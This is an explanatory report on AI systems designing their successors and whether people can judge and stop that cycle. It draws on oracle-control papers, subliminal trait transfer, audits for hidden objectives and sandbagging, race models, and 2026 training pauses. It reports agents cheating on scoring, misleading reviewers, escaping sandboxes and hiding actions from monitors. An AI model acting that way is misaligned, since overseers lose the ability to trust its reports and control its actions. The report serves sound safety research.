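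Kirgis and colleagues set up a harder test by leaving out the score. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data the model was prepared for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, including an extension, with $3,000 of model use and separate credits for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

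They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But the engineering had gone well. The agents debugged their machines, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of hours of chip time, and people had to fix only one fault in the surrounding software. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

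The agents lacked judgement. The one working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Neither spent half of its $3,000 budget. AI reviewers picked out many of the faults that the human experts later complained about, but listed them among minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims, and rarely went back to try something else.

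This is a small study, and the graders had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. But bias is unlikely to explain the scores, because both papers also broke the conference's page limit. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software, produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

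How much this matters for a design cycle depends on how much of AI development needs that sort of judgement, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. Anthropic argues that it needs rather little, because ideas on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart, and in between engineers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. A survey by Chen and colleagues found that AI improves itself most where something reliable can check the results, such as a formal proof checker, and least where it can rely only on its own assessment. A holder who asks for a more accurate oracle and keeps a private set of hard questions has such a check, so the cycle could get quite far on the work AI already does well. It would struggle when the score stopped rising and someone had to decide whether to abandon the whole approach.

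Anthropic has one piece of direct evidence about decisions like that. It collected 129 moments from real work between January and March 2026 when one of its researchers had taken a detour. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judging Claude preferred the ideas of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. Because the researcher had gone wrong in all of these cases, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. There the judging Claude preferred the models' ideas only about 20% of the time.

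Together, the two results suggest that replacing the researcher with Mythos Preview at every such decision would help overall only if the researcher went wrong more than about two thirds of the time (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 is about 0.5). Researchers at a leading company presumably go wrong less often than that. The model could still be useful as a second opinion if someone could tell in advance which decisions needed one.

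Another problem with the test is that nobody tried the models' suggestions. The judge knew that the researcher's choice had led to a detour but could only imagine where the model's choice would have led. This biases the comparison toward the model when the researcher's choice visibly failed and against the model when that choice visibly worked, so both results may be too extreme. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because every model faced the same moments.

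OpenAI's figures also suggest that people still have a good deal to do. In September 2026 the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, however, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure doesn't distinguish rescues from passing remarks. But if a successful half-day task usually needs somebody to step in, "under human direction" is an important part of the definition.

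High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August 2026. This may be strong evidence that people still make the decisions, but the fraction only measures the amount of text. Deciding to abandon a project takes one sentence, while building its replacement may take thousands of lines of code, so planning would be a small share of the output whether people or agents did it.

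### What companies can report about themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which grades the company's research and development work on a scale by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

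An index of 26% doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Suppose the percentage refers to working time. If the work that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people spend time supervising the work it does.

The ratings are also open to question because Anthropic had its own models produce them from Slack messages and other internal records. A model may take an agent's confident summary as proof that the agent led the task, even if a person made all the important decisions in an unrecorded conversation. If the raters made the same mistakes in both months, the rise from under 1% is still informative, even though the level is unreliable. But the rise could be exaggerated too if agents now write more of the records. Anthropic's test of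 coding sessions has a similar weakness. It found that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but a Claude model decided what counted as success.

Companies are still in the best position to say how their staff use AI, and figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and the software firm all show that the amount of work people hand over has risen very fast, which is almost certainly true. To tell whether this has sped up AI progress, a company would need to know what would have happened without the AI, and a company that has given the AI to everybody has no comparison group. At their own company, He and colleagues could estimate the effect of the tools only because developers had started using them at different times. Even then, their estimate of the average effect of adoption ranged from about 14% to 42% more pull requests, depending on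 the statistical method.

Companies also choose what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Chen and colleagues also say that outsiders know least about the most advanced work. Even when a company publishes two results, it may give one more prominence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents the 64% result with a chart and several sentences in the main text, but puts the 20% result in a footnote.

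Outside access would help with some of this. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to what its employees have. The evaluators could regrade a sample of the index by hand, or ask the researchers whose detours were used in the next-step test whether the model's suggestion would have worked. They could not supply the missing comparison unless the company withheld its AI from some of its staff for a while, which would be expensive and unpopular.

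A less painful option is for companies to publish their budgets. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that include the capital share of spending on AI research, which is the part spent on things like chips rather than people. If a company also disclosed how much of its computing went to running AI researchers and how much to experiments, outsiders could estimate the weight on people in the research-growth model without relying on a salary estimate from 2024.

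## Whether people can judge a successor they could not have designed

A holder can find out whether a successor is faster, cheaper to run or more accurate than the current oracle by giving both the same questions, without knowing how either works. It is much harder to find out what the successor aims at, if it aims at anything, or what it will do in situations nobody has tried. Those properties matter most if the successor will be used to design another AI.

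### What a test can show

| Property of the successor | How the holder can test it | What the test may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time both oracles on the same questions | Rare questions on which the successor stalls |
| Accuracy | Ask questions whose answers somebody already knows | Questions nobody can answer yet, which are the reason for wanting a better oracle |
| Cost | Add up the computing each answer uses | The cost of acting on a wrong answer |
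| Aims | Watch its behaviour in many situations, or study its internal workings | A different aim that leads to the same behaviour in all of them |
| Behaviour in new situations | Try situations that resemble them | Whatever makes the new situations different |

Suppose two successors both score full marks on 10,000 test questions. One has learned to give correct answers, and the other has learned to give answers that examiners mark as correct. If the answer key has no mistakes, examiners can't tell the two apart, and another 10,000 questions of the same kind wouldn't help. Their answers first differ on a question that the examiners get wrong, and the second successor gets the higher mark on it.

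*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes "crisp" research tasks, on which experts reliably agree about the right answer, from "fuzzy" ones, on which reasonable experts may differ. Making an AI more capable is mostly crisp work, because engineers can train a model, measure it and adjust. Making it safe involves many more fuzzy tasks. Nobody can responsibly put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does, so researchers use substitutes such as honesty tests and judge how much they can conclude from the results. In one design cycle, a team can therefore get reliable feedback about an AI's ability but poor feedback about its safety.

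### An acceptance rule

The forum post *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, by a writer using the name jacobt, gives an exact rule for replacing one problem-solving program with another. The program works on problems whose answers a computer can check efficiently, such as finding a proof or writing software to a precise specification. One of its problems is to write a better version of itself. A new version replaces the old one if it has a higher score:

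score = average performance on sample problems − k × length of the program

Performance on each problem runs from 0 to 1 and includes a deduction for computing time. Length is the size of the compressed code, and k sets how much it counts. Without the deduction for length, a program that stored the best known human answers to the sample problems would win, even though it would be useless on anything else.

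The table applies the rule to three invented candidates, with k at 0.00001 per bit.

| Program | Performance | Length in bits | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The present program | 0.70 | 10,000 | 0.600 | |
| A, which uses a better method | 0.74 | 11,000 | 0.630 | Adopted |
| B, which stores known answers | 0.95 | 60,000 | 0.350 | Rejected |
| C, which is A plus a function that runs only on problems unlike the samples | 0.74 | 11,500 | 0.625 | Adopted |

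The rule works well against B. C passes because the rule compares each candidate only with the present program, and the 500 extra bits lower C's score by much less than the better method raises it. Further rounds would tend to remove the extra function, since deleting it raises the score, but C might run for some time before then.

An unwanted aim that improves performance is a worse problem, because no later round would remove it. In the comments on the post, jacobt accepted that "goal drift" might occur, where a program pursues some other goal that happens to make it good at the sample problems. Another participant thought the deduction for length could make this more likely. A general ability to model the world and pursue goals may take less code than a separate trick for every kind of problem, so a rule that favours short programs could favour an agent.

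The post's main defence is that the system is short-sighted. A version earns its score from its immediate performance, so it gains nothing from an answer that would help it or its descendants later. To illustrate this, jacobt imagined a person locked in a room and rewarded for solving problems, one of which is to design a successor. One reader replied that he would build a hidden function into the successor to set himself free. jacobt answered that the person dies before the successor starts work and has no reason to care what it does.

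This is a good reason to expect that the rule won't *reward* a plot. It doesn't show that the winning program has no aims beyond the next problem, because the score doesn't measure that. Another reader asked what would happen if the first program already had aims of its own and knew how the experiment worked. It could write an excellent successor that shared those aims, and the successor would pass. The answer was to start with a program that has no such aims, which is sound advice but works only if the holder can tell whether a program has them.

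The deduction for length also has much less effect with neural networks. Two networks with the same architecture have the same number of parameters, whatever they learned in training, so a network with an unwanted habit needn't be any longer than one without it. Without an effective deduction, the rule is simply to adopt whatever scores higher on a private test, which is how the imaginary company ended up with an agent by its fourth generation.

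### Checks on an oracle's answers

*Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 paper on controlling oracles, offers a wider set of checks. The oracle's holder can prefer answers that people can check, reverse or understand.

Some answers are far easier to check than to find. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but may take years to recover them from their product. This is partly true of designs, since engineers can build a system they could never have invented and measure how fast it runs. Those checks cover the first three tests in the table, but little of the last two.

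In principle, the holder can keep the old oracle and easily switch back to it from a successor. But switching back won't undo what people have already done with the successor's answers. And if a flaw turns up in the fifth generation, the holder has to work out whether the second, third and fourth have it too, since each helped design the next.

An engineer may understand a one-page architecture and a training recipe perfectly and still not know what the trained network will do. A holder who accepted only successors that people fully understood would probably have to reject every large language model in use today.

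Random verification suits an oracle that gives many answers of one kind. Suppose staff pick 1,000 answers at random, check each one thoroughly and find no errors. If the error rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^1000. At p = 0.3% this is about 5%, so the staff can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%.

A design cycle yields only one successor per generation, so the same calculation gives a weak limit on how many are flawed. After five sound successors in a row, the holder can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 45% of successors are flawed. After ten the limit is 26%, and getting it down to 0.3% would take 1,000 generations. Even these limits are too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that every item comes from the same source, while each successor has a different designer. It also assumes that a thorough check exists, and there is none for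 a successor's aims.

The holder could instead check a sample of a thousand of the successor's answers. This would put a likely upper limit on the error rate for questions like those in the sample, but it could miss rare flaws. A flaw that appears on one question in 100,000 has only about a 1% chance of showing up among 1,000, and the holder would need about 300,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

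Comparing several oracles works best on questions with a single right answer, where disagreement means at least one is wrong. Two oracles asked for a better AI could return different designs that are both good or both flawed, so it makes more sense to have one oracle criticise the other's design. If three oracles each wrongly approve 10% of flawed designs, and their mistakes are independent, all three will approve only one flawed design in a thousand. If they are copies that make the same mistakes, all three will approve one in ten.

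Finally, the paper suggests having the oracle certify other AIs. The certificate is just a yes or a no, which is too short to contain a blueprint, so it can't do much harm itself. But in a design cycle, the oracle best qualified to certify a design is usually the one that produced it, and that oracle may be unable to see the design's flaws.

### Two safer oracles that suit design badly

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two kinds of oracle that should be safe to consult even if they are superintelligent and would manipulate people to escape confinement. Each design removes either the reward for manipulation or the means of doing it.

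The first is the counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, with a small probability, an "erasure event" occurs. Nobody then sees the oracle's answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome, scores the answer and rewards the oracle. The rest of the time the oracle receives nothing and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is:

reward = I × S(F, o)

I is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise, F is the true value of the quantity being forecast, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule. One such rule is −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. The oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so it can't raise its score by influencing readers. Its best policy is to forecast what would happen if its forecast stayed secret.

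Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public saw a forecast, the company's profit changed to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the network forecast 6, publishing the forecast raised the profit to 7.8. As the design intends, the network's error fell to zero when its forecasts stayed secret but not when people read them.

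Asking such an oracle for a design is difficult because something has to score the design in an erasure event. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when an erasure occurs. For a successor, an automatic system would have to build, train and test a new AI from a design that no person had read. The holder would avoid manipulation by giving up review, and would do so repeatedly, because the oracle learns only from erasures. The score would also leave out the successor's aims, which an automatic system can't measure.

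*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasure events happen only inside the oracle's planning model, so the holder never has to hide a real answer. For design questions, though, that model would have to predict how an unbuilt AI would turn out. A holder who had a model that could do this reliably would already find it much easier to judge the successor.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal is the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only pick from a list of answers that people consider safe, such as yes and no. In one of their examples, people trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers. A one-megabyte program is eight million bits, so sending it would take 1.6 million such messages. Splitting it up this way doesn't work, because each piece might be harmless while the whole was not. The holder would have to verify and reward each answer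 before asking for the next, and nobody can verify five bits of a design.

A low-bandwidth oracle can still choose among designs that people have written. In a related example in the paper, an oracle picks one research project from a list, the holder funds that project and another chosen at random, and the oracle's reward depends on how much better its choice did than the random one. A company could do the same with 32 proposals from its own engineers. It would get the best of the 32, which may be worth a lot, but it would be limited to designs its staff could produce. The holder would also have to know that every design on the list is safe, which is what they wanted to find out.

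### How missed flaws accumulate

Suppose 20% of successors have a serious flaw and review catches 90% of these flaws. The chance that a flaw gets through in any one generation is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. The chance that at least one gets through over ten generations is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. This figure depends heavily on the share of flaws that review catches.

| Share of flaws that review catches | Chance that at least one passes in ten generations |
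|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 90% at first, then five points lower in each generation | 49% |

The last row may be the most realistic, because the designs become harder to follow while the reviewers stay the same and may have less time for each design.

The 18% is also optimistic because it assumes independence, which matters most for the 90% catch rate. A holder might get a figure like that from two reviewers who each catch 70% of flaws, since together they would catch 91% if their mistakes were unrelated. If they miss the same flaws, they catch only 70% between them, and the chance that a flaw passes within ten generations rises from 17% to 46%. If misses clustered while the average stayed at 2%, the chance of at least one would fall slightly.

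Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect such overlaps. AIs that share settings, training data and training methods will tend to make the same mistakes, and human reviewers also share biases. Training an AI on people's approval removes only the errors people notice, so those that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. A catch rate measured on ordinary human mistakes would then overstate how many of the oracle's mistakes reviewers catch. Some errors may not resemble human ones at all. For instance, an AI doing research might give a test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do.

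The holder can also end up far too confident when adding up evidence, even if no single study contains a mistake. In an example from the paper, an AI writes ten studies, each suggesting that its successor has no hidden plans. If each had a 30% chance of being misleading, independently of the others, the chance that all ten mislead would be about six in a million. But if all ten rest on one assumption about how such models work, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 10%.

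If reviewers miss a flaw, the flawed oracle designs the later successors and probably helps to review them. This doesn't change the 18%, which is the chance of a first miss. Scientists usually correct their errors by building on them and seeing what fails. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this will work for safety, because the failure that reveals the error could be the disaster the review was supposed to prevent.

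### Traits that pass through training data

Of all the parts of a design, people seem to have the best chance of spotting a problem in the training data, if they have time to read it. But a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests that reading it may not be enough.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers prompted one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats. They then had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982", and trained a second model, the student, on the results. The data never mentioned cats, but when asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" This effect, called subliminal learning, appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and in at least one open model.

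*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, published in September 2026, found that the effect is real but depends on the trait, the task and the model. One family of models, Ministral, didn't show it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect is fragile and disappears when training adjusts all of a model's settings. LoRA is a form of training that takes less computation because it leaves the original settings alone and adjusts a small number of added ones.

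*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the transfer to a "direction", a particular pattern in the network's internal activity. When the researchers pushed the teacher along this direction while it generated data, students chose cats about 20 times as often as an untrained reference model. When they removed the direction from the training data, the transfer stopped. This may offer a remedy, but it requires knowing which trait to look for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a trait related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than it picks up the teacher's own trait. A holder who tested the successor only for the old oracle's known quirks could miss related ones that the successor had acquired.

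The oracle could pass a hidden preference to its successor without writing the training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), a student trained only on its own outputs, each scored by a judge with a hidden preference. The student never saw any text from the judge, but the preference could still reach it through the scores. A holder might have thought it much safer to have the present oracle only score the successor's work than to let it write the training data.

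A holder has two reasons to worry less about this effect. Most of the traits in these experiments are trivial, and a liking for cats in a small model is very different from a dangerous aim in a large one. The effect is also easiest to avoid where it would matter most. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that it appears most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model, and *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* detected no transfer when the judge was a different model. A successor with a new architecture, trained from scratch, should therefore be less exposed than one made by further training of the present oracle. But a holder may choose further training because it is cheaper and quicker.

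### Looking for hidden behaviour

If the holder can't rule out a hidden trait by reading the design, they can examine the finished successor instead. Researchers practise this by planting a behaviour in a model and having others look for it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise on a model trained to have a hidden objective, with investigators who didn't know what the objective was.

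*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a standard test with 56 language models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and doesn't admit to it when asked. The paper also introduced an AI investigator that chooses among auditing tools. Its most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model being audited. Success depended a good deal on how the behaviour had been trained. Models that had learned it from written documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples of the behaviour, and extra training not to confess made models harder to audit.

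Auditors have so far done poorly at detecting models that hide their abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that auditors classified one of five models correctly at first and two of five later.

Planted behaviours let a holder measure the catch rate instead of guessing that it is 90%, but the measurement is imprecise. If an investigator found the planted behaviour in all 56 models, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5% at the usual confidence level, and the real uncertainty is larger because the models share only 14 behaviours. The bigger problem is that somebody had to think of each behaviour to plant it. A flaw from an oracle's own design might be of a kind nobody has thought of. It could also be easier to find, because nobody would have trained the successor to hide it.

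### AI that checks AI

One reply is that people won't have to do the checking alone. An oracle good enough to design a successor should also be good at finding faults in one, and criticizing a design is often easier than inventing one. AI already reviews code at Anthropic and finds bugs that engineers overlooked.

The best evidence in favour comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which AI agents worked on ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safety training. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying each for about half an hour on one chip and sharing their results. The models they were correcting were small, and the agents weren't allowed to have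 them imitate a stronger one.

The scoring is a considerable improvement on the forum post's rule. Each fault had three to five tests, and for each test the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They combined the shares using a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on one test and none on another would score zero, instead of the 40% an ordinary average would give. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general ability, and kept one further test for each fault entirely secret from the agents.

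The leading method improved on the untrained model in the secret test for all ten faults. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly worked in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains didn't carry over to other tests, which is a warning for a holder with a single private set of questions.

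Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them, which suggests that for faults people can already measure, human guidance adds little beyond the measurement.

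Another experiment is close to a design cycle. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best brought the early version to 65% on a safety audit covering all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full safety training, reached 72%. The best data set had only about 2,400 examples, few enough for a person to read in a week or so. A weaker AI can evidently help correct a stronger one, but the gap here was small. It was two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which in past data corresponds to roughly a third more training compute. A holder who skipped generations to save time would be asking the old oracle to correct a model much further ahead of it.

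The agents also cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts (2.4%), according to a monitor that examined all of them. In most of these cases, the agent reran the same method to get a higher score by chance, but in a few it tried to mislead the system reviewing its proposals. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a confirmed case of cheating. Chen and colleagues add that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that more determined ones might tamper with the scoring.

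All of this worked because people had already defined the faults and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues expect trouble with new or rare faults, since the agents need a test to improve against. They also expect safety work to fall behind work on ability once the important faults appear only in tasks lasting days, because each trial will then take much longer.

Bowkis and colleagues consider what happens beyond that point. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI supplies evidence that the next is safe, and people gradually hand over more of the assessment. One way to keep people in charge is to break a hard judgement into easier pieces. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue about a claim until they narrow their disagreement to one point that a person can decide. This helps if the pieces are easier, but some will still be matters of judgement, such as how much an experiment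 on one model reveals about another. Somebody then has to combine answers whose uncertainties are related, which existing methods don't handle well.

AI can therefore help people catch many more of the faults they know how to measure, so a holder has good reason to use it. For other faults, an AI reviewer may miss the same ones as the designer. The holder can reduce this overlap by using a reviewer derived from a different model, and can plant faults to see how many it finds. Chen and colleagues also suggest training a model on the faults that appeared in earlier generations to predict which new ones will appear in the next. There would be little data for this, because even a company with ten generations would have only nine examples of the change from one generation to the next.

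## Whether people would stop the cycle

Checking a successor helps only if the holder acts on a bad result, and the holder has reasons not to. The successor is probably better than the present oracle at whatever the holder wants. Another organisation may be building something similar, so a holder who waits could fall behind. The holder also has to decide whether to stop again in every generation.

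The risk of disaster accumulates over the generations. A holder of the AI who would refuse a single 40% chance of disaster might still accept a 5% chance ten times, which carries about the same total risk. Refusing a design once doesn't remove its risk, because the holder can still build it later.

If several organisations have such an AI, all of them must stop for the cycle to end. If five organisations each have a 90% chance of heeding a serious warning, and they decide independently, the chance that all five stop is about 59%. Real organisations watch what the others do, so their decisions are not independent.

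### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a contest between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

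A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Beating an equally careful rival is worth s × e more than losing to it, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is a higher risk of disaster if the team wins, which comes to ε/n because all n teams are equally likely to win. The gain and the cost balance when:

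s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, safety falls as enmity or the number of teams rises.

In the second case, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take the bigger risks. In the third, everyone knows everyone's capability. The most capable team then always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ (delta):

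s = Δ / e

When e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader's safety is only 0.3. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would have a reason to cut its own precautions and overtake it.

The table gives the chance of disaster from these formulas when µ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
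| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. More surprisingly, so does knowing more about their own strength or their rivals' progress. A team has more reason to take chances if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and µ is 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than to beat one.

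These percentages aren't estimates for real companies. The model has a single race with one winner, and even the safest team builds its AI, so nobody can stop. All teams have the same level of enmity and know the odds exactly. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested adding a government regulator. Another comment was that an AI might have to be safe in some respects to work well, which would weaken the trade-off between safety and speed.

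Unlike this race, a design cycle also has many rounds. The leader has the best oracle for designing the next one, so its lead might grow, and under the formula a larger lead would let it take more precautions. But the model doesn't show whether the leader would take them or go faster instead.

The result about knowledge applies only to knowledge of capability, and to teams that can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues point out that teams that coordinate could agree to leave the equilibrium, and that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust they would need. Inspections that let rivals check each other's precautions could therefore still reduce the risk.

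### Pauses and delays in 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that developers' earlier safety policies set conditions for halting development when safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic made such a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models, but dropped it from version 3.0 in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's policy has a similar exception, quoted by AINews, under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both policies make precautions depend on the competition, much as the model predicts.

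Even so, both companies stopped some of their training later that year. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded first by no longer running its frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI was also responding to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

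Other research and product work continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes outside estimates that the computing used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. The lasting cost may be larger, since OpenAI expects its new monitoring to add roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models.

The second pause began around 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming.

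Later in October, METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups hadn't verified the fixes, so outsiders have only the company's word for them.

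OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still gives it as an example of a model the company holds back. Of these cases, this comes closest to a holder rejecting a successor after a bad test. But the decision only kept the model from the public, and a company can use an unreleased model to help design the next one.

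Anthropic's record is similar. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. It said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks).

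On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, attributed the delay of at least six weeks to a higher safety standard, not to any incident. Smaller-scale research continues, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though the announcement may not have been the reason.

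These cases are good evidence that people can halt training when they want to, even while competing, but weaker evidence that they would stop a design cycle. OpenAI's two training pauses followed break-outs that anyone could recognise as a problem, whereas a successor with a subtly wrong aim might never cause a break-out. The shelved release and Anthropic's delay are more encouraging, because neither needed an accident first. Still, every pause with a known length was shorter than the 60 days of human work that the ten-generation example allowed in each generation. Anthropic's delay has no fixed end and may last longer.

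### Rules for stopping

If whoever controls the AI has to decide after each round whether to stop, they can give in and continue every time. A rule set in advance could determine what happens when the evidence is bad or missing.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI. By November it said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

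The main benefit of requiring a safety case is that training stops unless somebody shows that it is safe enough to continue. Without that requirement, halting a run takes proof that it is dangerous. The requirement helps when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be for a successor that people couldn't have designed. But the company still writes and judges the case, under the same pressure to continue.

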